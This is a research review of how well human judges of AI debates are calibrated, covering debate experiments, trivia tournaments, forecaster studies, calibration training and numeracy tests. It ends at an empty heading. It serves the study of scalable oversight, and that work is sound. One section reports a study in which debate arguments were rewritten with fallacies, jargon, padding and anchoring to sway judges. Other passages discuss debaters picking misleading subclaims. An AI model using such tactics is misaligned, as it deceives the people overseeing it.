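More recently, *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025) reports on trivia tournaments in which 17 teams of experienced players competed against each other and against three language models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A moderator read out clues that became steadily easier, and a team could buzz in to answer at any point. Teams lost points for wrong answers, so they had reason to buzz only when confident.

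The human teams were generally less accurate than the best models but better at knowing when to answer. In a separate survey of 15 players, on most questions, people whose current guess was right would buzz more than half the time, while the models stayed below 45%. The models were also more likely to buzz with a wrong answer. But buzzing mostly measures resolution and doesn't show whether players would be right 90% of the time when they said 90%.

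The comparison was also biased against the models, which are now several generations old. The question writers could see GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence as they wrote. They revised the clues so that it would keep guessing wrong until near the end, while editors kept the clues clear to people. By Gigerenzer and colleagues' reasoning, selecting questions this way should make models look overconfident.

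In a debate, the human judge faces questions selected in this way, and the debaters can keep getting better at selecting tricky ones, unlike a quiz writer who picks a few and stops. A judge has some advantages over a quiz participant, including the relevant passages, time to read them and an opposing debater looking for mistakes. Gigerenzer and colleagues' theory covers only quick judgements, so it doesn't predict how much these advantages would help.

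Their experiment could be adapted to find out. Researchers could take a few hundred subclaims with known answers, let debaters choose which ones to argue over, and have judges assess those along with a random sample from the same set. If both sets of subclaims come with the same kind of arguments, the difference in judges' overconfidence would show how much the debaters' choice adds to it.

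## How well calibrated human judges of AI debates have been

In five experiments, researchers asked people who judged a debate how confident they were in the final answer, but not how probable they thought any subclaim was. In the experiments that compared debate with one-sided advice, judges were usually better calibrated after a debate. But in four of the five experiments, the most confident judges were wrong more often than their confidence implied.

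### Debates about a story the judge hasn't read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran written debates with 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Each debate was over two possible answers to a question about a science-fiction story. The debaters had read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal.

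For comparison, some judges took part in consultancy, where they questioned a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In some sessions, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or adviser.

Judges stated a probability for each answer at every turn. They were scored on their final probabilities with a logarithmic rule, minus a small penalty for each extra round, and they learned the right answer after each session.

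| Setting | Sessions | Judges right | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0.11 |
| Human adviser | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Some of this error is due to chance. If perfectly calibrated judges had spread their reports evenly over five bins, their measured error would have averaged about 0.06 in 154 sessions and 0.07 in 96. With samples this small, the gap between 0.11 and 0.17 could also be due to chance.

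The overconfidence near certainty is clearer because it appeared in all four settings when judges reported confidence of 90% or more. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right 88% of the time. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident.

A logarithmic scoring rule penalises confident mistakes heavily. With logarithms to base 2, a judge who always says 50% scores −1. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, or no better than −0.75 once the penalties for extra rounds are added back. A judge who was right equally often but always gave 84% to the answer they favoured would have scored −0.63, so the judges did worse by varying their confidence than they would have by keeping it at 84%.

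Haste may explain part of this. In a quarter of the human debates that judges got wrong, they decided after a single round, before either debater could answer the other. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of question with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* and found underconfidence instead. They trained 30 judges and kept 21 who agreed with the others and explained their answers well. These judges made 953 judgements without learning the right answers. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a single adviser.

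In debates where judges only read a finished transcript, they reported at least 75% confidence in 65% of their answers, and 94% of those answers were right. If overall accuracy was 88%, judges were right on about 77% of the remaining answers, even though they reported less than 75% confidence in each.

Two differences between the experiments help reconcile their results. Khan and colleagues' scale stopped at 95%, so judges could not report the near-certainty that was misplaced in the earlier experiment. Their judges were also right more often, and people tend to be underconfident when they get most questions right.

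### Claims people already have opinions about

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose claims about COVID-19 because many people have opinions about it. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Each judge called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after three rounds with GPT-4o. GPT-4o acted as a single adviser in 448 sessions and as two debaters in another 448.

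The Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with an adviser. Rahman and colleagues interpret these as changes in calibration, but the Brier score also improves when judges get more answers right. Murphy's decomposition separates the two effects. The fourth column below is the score judges would have received if they had always reported their group's overall accuracy, and the last column is how much their actual ratings added to that score.

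| | Judges right | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before adviser | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After adviser | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

A little over half of the improvement with debate came from judges giving more correct answers, and the rest came from confidence ratings that better matched whether their answers were correct. The single adviser made judges' results worse almost entirely through their confidence ratings. Even after debate, calibration error was still larger than resolution. Judges in both formats were most overconfident when their ratings were above 80.

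There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. First, the scale doesn't measure probability. Someone guessing between true and false has a 50% chance of being right but could sensibly rate their confidence at 10 out of 100, which the Brier score treats as a 10% chance of being right.

Second, Rahman and colleagues chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already done the adviser sessions, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The nearly equal starting scores suggest that the judges knew no more about COVID-19 than the full group, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, and they already had practice.

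*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* avoids the practice problem because each of its 507 participants took part in only one session. They chose between two statements about a little-known area of science, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. About half began with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 acted as both debaters or as the single adviser.

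In one version of the experiment, the final question was about a different fact on the same topic, to test whether what judges learned would carry over.

| | Participants | Right, before and after | Mean confidence, before and after | Confidence minus accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3%, 57.6% | 58.2, 67.9 | 17, 10 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6%, 58.4% | 53.1, 57.1 | 3, −1 |
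| Single adviser | 80 | 51.3%, 48.8% | 57.4, 73.4 | 6, 25 |

The single adviser made people much more confident but no more accurate. Debate raised accuracy by a statistically significant 16 points, from below chance to 57.6%. With 92 judges, the margin of error on that final figure is about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing.

Judges' confidence was somewhat informative about their accuracy. Among judges from the debates and group discussions combined, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more. This high-confidence group was still overconfident by at least ten points if their ratings are read as probabilities.

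### Why a second debater might help

A lone adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right, and leaves the judge to think of objections. Koriat and colleagues' experiments suggested that people are bad at this, so one-sided advice should make judges more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones. In a debate, an opponent supplies the objections, which should be stronger when the answer is wrong.

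Some of the data fit this explanation well. Among Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges, those who were wrong both before and after the session became 20 points more confident with a single adviser and about 10 points more confident with a debate.

These judges still became 10 points more confident in a wrong answer; debate only limited the increase. Average confidence also rose by about 10 points in the debates with Claude Opus 4.5, and overconfidence shrank only because accuracy rose more. So debate seems to improve calibration largely by correcting answers, and less by making people cautious.

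In the GPT-4 sessions, judges' calibration error was 0.16 with two debaters and 0.17 with one adviser, so hearing both sides was not enough to make them noticeably better calibrated. On a five-point scale, judges gave GPT-4 debaters 1.6 for responding to their opponents' arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Judges have little reason to change their minds when an opponent doesn't find the flaw in an argument. The result suggests that the benefit of debate depends on the quality of the objections, but it is a poor guide to what AI debaters would do now, because GPT-4 was much weaker than current models.

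The comparison also somewhat favors debate, because these advisers argued for the wrong answer about half the time by design. A real adviser might be right far more often, and trusting it would then be less of a mistake.

### Confidence in the more persuasive side

Debaters who are trained to win may learn to sound convincing rather than to find flaws. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much this would matter. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the 68 debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement. The rewritten side used logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or extra length, or kept returning to facts from the opening as an anchor. Each of 369 participants judged one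 debate and received a 50-cent bonus if they identified the culprit.

The rewriting moved judgements towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the rewriting had swayed at least one of six language models, so rewriting that wasn't selected this way might have a smaller effect.

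Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. This scale can't measure calibration, but it can show whether confident judges are right more often. Here they weren't, and fewer than half of the 107 people who answered 6 or 7 identified the culprit. Confidence was slightly better at predicting who would side with the manipulated argument. Each extra point raised the odds of doing so by about 19%, although this result only just reached statistical significance.

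The 30% of people who correctly named the manipulated side chose that side less often than the others did (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate at identifying the culprit. This makes sense because the manipulated side was accusing the real culprit in half of the debates.

Judges were right only about 52% of the time overall, so most had learned almost nothing from the debate about who was guilty. This may be why their confidence was uninformative here.

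Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the difference to speaking order, but that side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier. Swapping the order within each story would distinguish the two explanations.

### Several judges instead of one

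If individual judges are unreliable, a protocol could use several. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tests this with votes and with discussion.

After the experiments, the researchers sorted 216 people who had read the same debates into 72 groups of three, whose members never met, and counted their answers as votes. A simple majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more confident judges more weight raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, weighting made 47 groups correct instead of 45, which is far too small a difference to show that weighting helps.

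The weighted vote was right only 44% of the time in groups where most members had started with a false belief about the topic, and 86% of the time where most had started with a true one.

Discussion made people surer without making them more accurate. In one experiment, 127 people read a debate, gave an answer, and then talked it over in small chat groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their mean confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. In another, 105 people discussed the debate with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Confidence again rose by five points, while accuracy rose by three points, which was not statistically significant. Protocols that use judges' probabilities would be safer collecting them before any discussion.

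### The missing test on subclaims

Calibration on final answers may be a poor guide to calibration on subclaims. The judges in these experiments had to weigh a whole argument, often about a text they couldn't read. In prover-estimator debate, a person answers one narrow question with the relevant evidence in front of them, which should be easier. But the prover chooses that question, and may choose one that people tend to get wrong.

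The version with a related final question comes closest to testing calibration on subclaims, and judges' average confidence in that version nearly matched their accuracy. But the final question was about a separate fact, and the debated answer did not depend on it.

In its research agenda, UK AISI describes prover-estimator debate as untested and asks researchers to try it with human participants. It also asks for experiments on whether small changes to the inputs of such protocols produce large changes in the results, and says it knows of no earlier work on this.

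The previous section proposed comparing the subclaims that debaters choose with a random sample of subclaims. That comparison could use science-fiction stories, because people who have read a story could determine from the text which subclaims are true.

Such a test would have to be fairly large. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, the honest prover loses its guarantee if judges reject more than one in 64 true subclaims. To show with 95% confidence that they reject fewer than that, judges would have to accept about 190 independent true subclaims in a row. The judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates were wrong about one time in eight when they were at least 95% sure.

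## Expertise, outcome feedback and training

Weather forecasters and expert bridge players are well calibrated in their own fields, so some people learn to state accurate probabilities, but many other experts don't. If organisers knew what causes this difference, they could use it to choose or train debate judges.

### Professions compared

Meteorologists are the standard example of good calibration. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied their forecasts in 1977. The average Brier score for rain or snow the next day was 0.13, according to Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*. But Brier scores on different questions aren't comparable, so the table compares other groups by the gap between their average confidence and their share of correct answers:

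| Group | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|
| Political experts in Philip Tetlock's 2005 study | 12 points |
| Participants in the laboratory studies reviewed by Juslin and colleagues | 9 points |
| Volunteers in a US government forecasting tournament | 2 points |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | −8 points |

Tetlock's experts were more than 20 points overconfident about long-term developments in their own fields, but about 3 points overconfident about short-term developments in other fields. Because both the field and the time span differ, this comparison doesn't prove that expertise made them overconfident. Specialists were no more accurate than people forecasting outside their field.

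*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 intelligence analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. About 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%, and the analysts' main fault was underconfidence. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variance in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best forecasters in Tetlock's study.

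These forecasts may have been easier than Tetlock's. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it wasn't clear whether the event had happened. Including those, with partial credit for partial outcomes, would raise the Brier score from 0.074 to 0.090, which is still good. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* reports the same mix of good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". It also reports no evidence that easy topics explain the analysts' success.

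Experience improved the analysts' resolution but not their calibration. For a random pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, senior analysts gave the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, and junior analysts about 91%. The two groups were similarly underconfident. In the forecasting tournament, people's ratings of their own expertise on a question had little relation to either their accuracy or their calibration.

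### Is quick feedback the reason?

The usual explanation for good calibration is quick, clear feedback on many similar judgements. A meteorologist learns the next day whether it rained, and a bridge player learns within minutes whether a bid succeeded. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, add racetrack bettors to this group and describe doctors making diagnoses as overconfident. Doctors see what happens to many of their patients, but the outcome may not reveal whether the diagnosis was right. A patient may recover because of the treatment or despite it, and Mandel and Barnes point out that a doctor whose patient recovers is unlikely to question the original judgement.

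There is also a theoretical reason to expect feedback to help. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) show that judges who learn every outcome before making their next judgement can always expect to be calibrated. Judges who get no feedback can expect this for a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent.

Suppose a judge has to assess 100 trials from an unfamiliar field, and thinks it equally likely that 90% or 50% of them are sound. Without feedback, the judge's best report for each trial is 70%, even though the judge knows that the true share will be near 90% or near 50%. The judge can soon learn which from feedback. If nine of the first ten trials are sound, the odds are about 40 to 1 in favor of the 90% share, and the judge's next report should be 89%. Subclaims chosen by the same debater are linked in a similar way, because the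 judge doesn't know at first how good that debater is at finding misleading ones.

But the intelligence analysts were well calibrated without systematic feedback. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability was important instead. Analysts have to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers, and a manager reviewed each forecast before it went out. Accountability could also explain why the analysts were more underconfident about important topics and harder questions. Making debate judges defend their reports might reduce their overconfidence too, but if it made them equally cautious about true subclaims, it would hurt honest debaters.

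Forecasters in the tournament regularly saw their Brier scores, but those with three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Moore and colleagues still suspect that the feedback mattered, but every forecaster received it, so we can't tell from the tournament how they would have done without it. Comparing professions doesn't settle the question either, because they differ in too many other ways. Training experiments are more informative because researchers can give feedback to some people and withhold it from others.

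### What different kinds of feedback teach

Outcome feedback is the correct answer, given to judges after each estimate. Performance feedback is a summary of their record, such as a calibration curve. Subject-matter feedback is information about the topic, such as which symptoms point to pneumonia.

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the classic experiments on performance feedback. Participants answered 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, then spent a few minutes discussing their calibration curve and scores with an experimenter. Their calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first discussion. A second experiment with three sessions had the same pattern. Such a sudden improvement is more likely to be a simple correction, such as saying 100% less often, than a growing ability to recognise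 doubtful answers.

In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal (1992) had people make 55 forecasts about football games in each of four sessions. Feedback on calibration reduced overconfidence but didn't improve resolution. Feedback on resolution didn't improve anything, perhaps because people who learn that they pick winners poorly still don't know how to pick them better.

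Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared performance feedback with teaching the subject. In their study, 84 students who knew little about art history viewed 100 slides of artworks and estimated the probability that each work came from the later of two periods. Some students then spent two to five minutes with an experimenter, who explained their calibration curve and advised them to avoid extreme answers where appropriate. Others heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. Each set had equal numbers of hard and easy slides.

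| | Hard slides: share right, before and after | Hard slides: overconfidence, before and after | Easy slides: share right, before and after | Easy slides: overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance feedback | 56%, 58% | 19, 11 points | 73%, 75% | 4, −2 points |
| Art history lecture | 57%, 71% | 18, 18 points | 74%, 81% | 4, 11 points |
| Control | 58%, 60% | 19, 17 points | 75%, 79% | 5, 2 points |

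Performance feedback lowered confidence on both sets of slides, which left students slightly underconfident on the easy ones. The lecture made students more accurate and improved their resolution on the hard slides from 0.054 to 0.092, while the control group's resolution hardly changed. But it raised their confidence by about 15 points on both sets, which roughly matched their gain in accuracy on the hard slides and was twice their gain on the easy ones.

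Moore and colleagues describe a similar result from 1965, when Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists more and more details of patients' lives. The psychologists' confidence in their diagnoses grew more than their accuracy did. Teaching debate judges about clinical trials might therefore help them recognise flawed trials but also make them overconfident in their verdicts.

Outcome feedback has had mixed effects on calibration. Kelly and Mandel cite studies in which it improved calibration, and others in which it turned overconfidence into underconfidence or made people overconfident through hindsight. One difficulty is that judges can learn little about their calibration from a single outcome, so they would have to tally many answers at each level of confidence.

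*Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, who chose the larger of two urban areas and stated their confidence. One group learned after each choice whether it was right, and after each block of questions what share they had got right. Another group also received a score for each answer, based on a modified logarithmic rule, and learned after each block how over- or underconfident they had been. Neither group's calibration improved. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking were better calibrated overall.

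This is hard to reconcile with the earlier successes. In the older experiments, someone explained the results in person, and Stone and Opel's students could look at their own curves and notes during the second test. But in-person explanation may not be essential. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice studied 153 business students who each made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of training modestly reduced their overconfidence. That study was exploratory and much smaller than Martin and Mandel's, so it would be unwise to expect much from brief automated feedback.

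### Courses for forecasters and analysts

The tournament provides the best evidence that the effects of training can last. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made nearly 500,000 forecasts on 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training. The training covered checking how often similar events had happened before, averaging several opinions, and avoiding both overconfidence and excessive caution. It included a practice test with feedback.

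| | Average confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training reduced overconfidence mainly by making people less confident, while teamwork mostly made them more accurate. The benefit of training didn't fade over the forecasting year, even though the questions covered many subjects. However, the volunteers were unusually well educated and motivated, and they kept receiving scores, which may have helped them retain what they learned.

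Training also didn't eliminate overconfidence at the top of the scale. Across all forecasters, events given a 95% probability happened 90% of the time, but events given 100% happened only 84% of the time. The trained groups showed the same drop.

A course that lowers confidence can do harm if people weren't overconfident before taking it. Kelly and Mandel tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course included repeated quizzes with feedback, and taught the analysts to imagine that an answer was wrong and explain why. It also taught them to check their confidence by choosing between a bet on their answer and a bet on a wheel whose chance of winning equaled their stated confidence. This choice is much like a row of the price list that Healy and Kagel recommend.

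The analysts took two kinds of test about the populations of large cities. They judged statements true or false and rated their confidence, and they gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true population. Before the course, they were overconfident about their ranges but underconfident about their true-or-false answers. The course improved the ranges but made them even more underconfident about the true-or-false answers.

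Averaged over both tests, the analysts' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 21 points before the course and by only 1 point afterwards, but the second gap is small because opposite errors on the two tests cancelled out. Individual analysts' gains on the two tests were also uncorrelated, which suggests that the course lowered their confidence without making them better at recognising when they were right.

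The study had no control group, so something other than the course could have contributed. Harder questions in the second test don't explain the growing underconfidence, because the fall in the share of correct true-or-false answers from 80% to 76% would by itself have made the analysts look less underconfident.

### Learning from an AI model's uncertainty

AI models can also be used to teach calibration, because they can attach a probability to every example. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, the white-blood-cell study mentioned earlier, tests whether people can learn from those probabilities. Hegeman and colleagues recruited 300 novices online to judge the probability that each cell in a series of images was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer.

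Participants first studied 40 examples, then went through three phases:

1. They judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each one.
2. They judged another 100 cells and saw an AI model's prediction after each one, but not the correct answer.
3. They judged 180 cells, including some repeats, without feedback or AI predictions. Their Brier score in this phase set their chance of winning a $4 bonus.

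Everyone saw predictions from the same image classifier, which was right about 94% of the time. A third of the participants saw its original probabilities, which were too close to 50% because the model was trained to predict average human judgements. Another third saw recalibrated probabilities, which were above 90% or below 10% for more than four-fifths of the cells. The rest saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast". The results compare the first phase with the last, counting each cell only once.

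| What participants saw | Calibration error, before and after | Slope α, before and after | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious probabilities | 0.063, 0.041 | 0.29, 0.55 | 3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062, essentially unchanged | 0.28, essentially unchanged | 3.0 points |
| Labels only | 0.067, essentially unchanged | 0.29, 0.33 | 2.6 points |

Only the cautious probabilities improved calibration. They raised the slope α, which is below 1 when reports are too extreme. For a judge with no lean towards either answer, a report of 95% then corresponded to a frequency of about 83% instead of 70%. This was a large improvement, but the reports of participants who saw cautious probabilities were still too extreme.

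The experiment also gives reason to doubt that outcome feedback improves calibration. Every participant had seen 100 correct answers in the first phase, yet the other two groups were about as badly calibrated in the last phase as before.

Participants could have become better calibrated by learning which cells were hard to classify, or just by becoming less confident about all of them. To distinguish between these explanations, Hegeman and colleagues recalibrated each person's reports from both phases. Recalibration undoes a uniform reduction in confidence, so any remaining improvement would have to come from judging individual cells better. Very little improvement remained, and the three groups did not obviously differ, even though the labels had contained no information about which cells were difficult. This analysis was exploratory and relied on comparing graphs. The group that saw cautious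 probabilities improved in resolution by 0.010, but not clearly more than the others.

People seem to have copied the model's general level of confidence. That helped here because the model was cautious and the beginners were overconfident. A more confident model could make people's calibration worse. Hegeman and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people's confidence moved towards an AI system's, which made most of the initially overconfident people worse calibrated. Debate judges who spend hours reading confident AI debaters might also copy their confidence.

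The improvement may not last or carry over to other tasks, since the experiment took place in one session with one kind of image. Hegeman and colleagues also don't want the results used to justify secretly distorting a model's probabilities. They think the accurate figures should stay available and any changes made for teaching should be disclosed.

### From practice questions to subclaims

Training that only shifts a judge's confidence uniformly is of limited use to a debate protocol, because a recalibration curve can make the same change without training. Mandel and Barnes corrected the intelligence analysts' underconfidence by multiplying the log-odds of every forecast by 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. The typical gap between forecasts and frequencies fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. They chose the multiplier using the same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.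 A curve is also easy to change if the judge's errors change, whereas a judge who has learned to be cautious may find that habit hard to unlearn.

That matters because debates may not produce the same errors as practice questions. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges were overconfident when they were at least 90% sure and tended to be underconfident below that. Training them to be less confident would help with the overconfidence but worsen the underconfidence. It could also hurt an honest prover in prover-estimator debate. If a judge went from giving true subclaims 99% to giving them 95%, the error would grow from one point to five, well above the 1.6 points at which the prover loses its guarantee in the earlier example.

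The evidence on transfer is mixed even when nobody is trying to mislead the judge. After training, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants did somewhat better on several related tasks but no better on two others. The analysts' gains didn't carry over between two tests on the same subject. The tournament results are more encouraging. An hour of training helped with varied questions for most of a year, but those forecasters could see how their earlier forecasts had turned out.

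Teaching judges the subject is more promising, because it can improve resolution, which a recalibration curve can't. A curve could then correct any overconfidence the teaching caused. It is unclear whether the new knowledge would still help when a debater chooses the subclaims. Stone and Opel's slides came from the collection for a standard art-history survey, so the features taught in the lecture were probably a good guide to most of them. A debater who wanted misleading subclaims would look for exceptions, such as a trial with the usual signs of careful work but a flaw the course didn't cover.

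Judges would also get little feedback in practice. In the payment scheme described earlier, specialists check 50 of 1,000 subclaims. If ten judges share the work, each learns the outcomes of about five subclaims, whereas a single feedback session in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiment covered 200 answers. The organisers could pool all 50 results to look for a shared bias, but if about 85% of the checked subclaims were true, the margin of error on that share would be about ten percentage points in either direction.

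## Numeracy and thinking style as predictors of calibration

Instead of training judges, organisers could choose people who are already good at stating probabilities. Psychologists have tried to identify such people with short tests of mathematical skill and thinking style. The tests predict the overall accuracy of forecasts fairly well, but predict calibration less well.

### Four traits and how to test them

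Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, especially percentages and risks. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check an answer that comes to mind quickly. Actively open-minded thinking is the willingness to consider evidence against one's own beliefs. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning.

| Trait | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Numeracy | A drug causes nausea in 30 of 600 patients. What percentage is that? | 5% |
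| Cognitive reflection | A notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together. The notebook costs $2 more than the pen. What does the pen cost? | 10 cents, though many people first think of 20 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." | Agreement counts as open-minded |
| Fluid intelligence | Which number comes next: 2, 3, 5, 9, 17? | 33, because the gap doubles each time |

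The statement about revising beliefs comes from *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, and the other examples are invented. Open-mindedness is the easiest of the four to fake, because an applicant can usually tell which answer looks better.

### Numeracy and calibration

The best evidence on numeracy comes from *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy for the calibration* (Winman, Juslin and colleagues, 2014), which tested 213 adults from the Uppsala area of Sweden. Each participant judged whether 100 statements about countries were true, such as that France is larger than Costa Rica, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 50% to 100%. The researchers drew the statements at random rather than picking ones likely to mislead.

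The table shows how the results correlated with numeracy and with Raven's matrices, a test of fluid intelligence in which people complete a pattern of shapes. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| | Numeracy | Raven's matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| Calibration error | −0.33 | −0.22 |
| Resolution | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Incoherent answers about pairs of statements | −0.21 | −0.14 |

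In a study by Winman and colleagues, the more numerate half of the participants had almost no overconfidence on average, while the less numerate half were overconfident. Numeracy still predicted calibration after they controlled for age, gender, fluid intelligence and the number of correct answers. But the correlation between numeracy and calibration was 0.33, so numeracy accounted for only about 11% of the variation between people.

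Winman and colleagues suggest that less numerate people use the probability scale unevenly. If 50%, 60% and 70% feel much alike, a person who is only slightly surer than if they were guessing may say 70%. In their model, this unevenness works like a slope α below 1 in the linear-in-log-odds model. The calibration curves of less numerate participants were indeed flatter and more curved. Noisier answers could also produce overconfidence on a scale that starts at 50%, so their explanation isn't certain.

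Participants also judged pairs of statements joined by "and". In half of the cases, they gave the pair a higher probability than one of its parts, although a pair can't be more probable than either part. Numeracy did little to prevent this error, which even the most numerate participants often made. Overconfidence was also higher for pairs (about 10 points) than for single statements (about 4 points), regardless of numeracy. Estimates for a subclaim that combines two facts may therefore be unreliable even when the judges are carefully chosen.

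For debate, the weakest correlation with numeracy, the one with resolution, is the most important, because recalibration can't supply resolution.

### Predicting accuracy is easier

Many studies of good forecasters measure only overall accuracy, which combines calibration with resolution. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave 170 people a set of tests lasting about 103 minutes and asked them to forecast quantities related to economics, politics and entertainment. Average test scores correlated at −0.70 with forecasting error, and the correlation was nearly the same in a second study of 1,194 people. For a 17-minute selection of tests, it was −0.61. One of the most useful tests measures denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 in 100 is more than 1 in 10.

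The same 170 people took a general-knowledge quiz that measured their calibration, which the tests predicted much less well. The next table shows those results alongside correlations with forecasting accuracy from *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), which studied volunteers in one season of a US government tournament and paid online workers in the next.

| Test | Accuracy, 326 volunteers | Accuracy, 547 paid workers | Quiz calibration, 170 people |
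|---|---|---|---|
| Number series | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Berlin Numeracy Test | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Cognitive reflection | 0.22 | Not tested | 0.14 |
| Matrices | 0.10 | Not tested | 0.21 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.20 | 0.04 | Not tested |

With 170 people, each correlation in the last column has a margin of error of about 0.15, but the 0.05 for numeracy is still clearly lower than the 0.33 in Uppsala. One possible reason is that the Berlin test is very short, whereas Winman and colleagues averaged three numeracy tests.

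Quiz calibration was more closely related to how many quiz questions people got right (0.44). That may be the hard-easy effect again, since a quiz is easier for people who know more. Merkle and colleagues found the calibration score so uninformative about general ability that they suggested dropping it from the set of tests.

The tests probably predicted accuracy better in this study than in the tournament because everyone answered the same questions. The tournament volunteers chose which questions to answer and answered an average of only about 14 each, so luck and the choice of questions affected their scores more. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in an earlier tournament in 2015, with matrix reasoning as the strongest predictor, but they too measured accuracy with Brier scores, which don't reflect calibration alone.

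Open-mindedness may help mainly by making people look for more information. In *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013) let people gather information before estimating uncertain quantities. Open-minded people gathered more and did better, while persistence and enjoyment of thinking didn't predict performance. A debate judge who can ask for another round might benefit in this way, but one who sees only a fixed set of passages couldn't. Open-mindedness also predicted calibration in the training experiments by Martin and Mandel.

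The near-zero correlation among the paid workers is weak evidence that open-mindedness doesn't matter, because their answers to the questionnaire were too inconsistent with one another to measure the trait reliably.

### Is calibration a stable trait?

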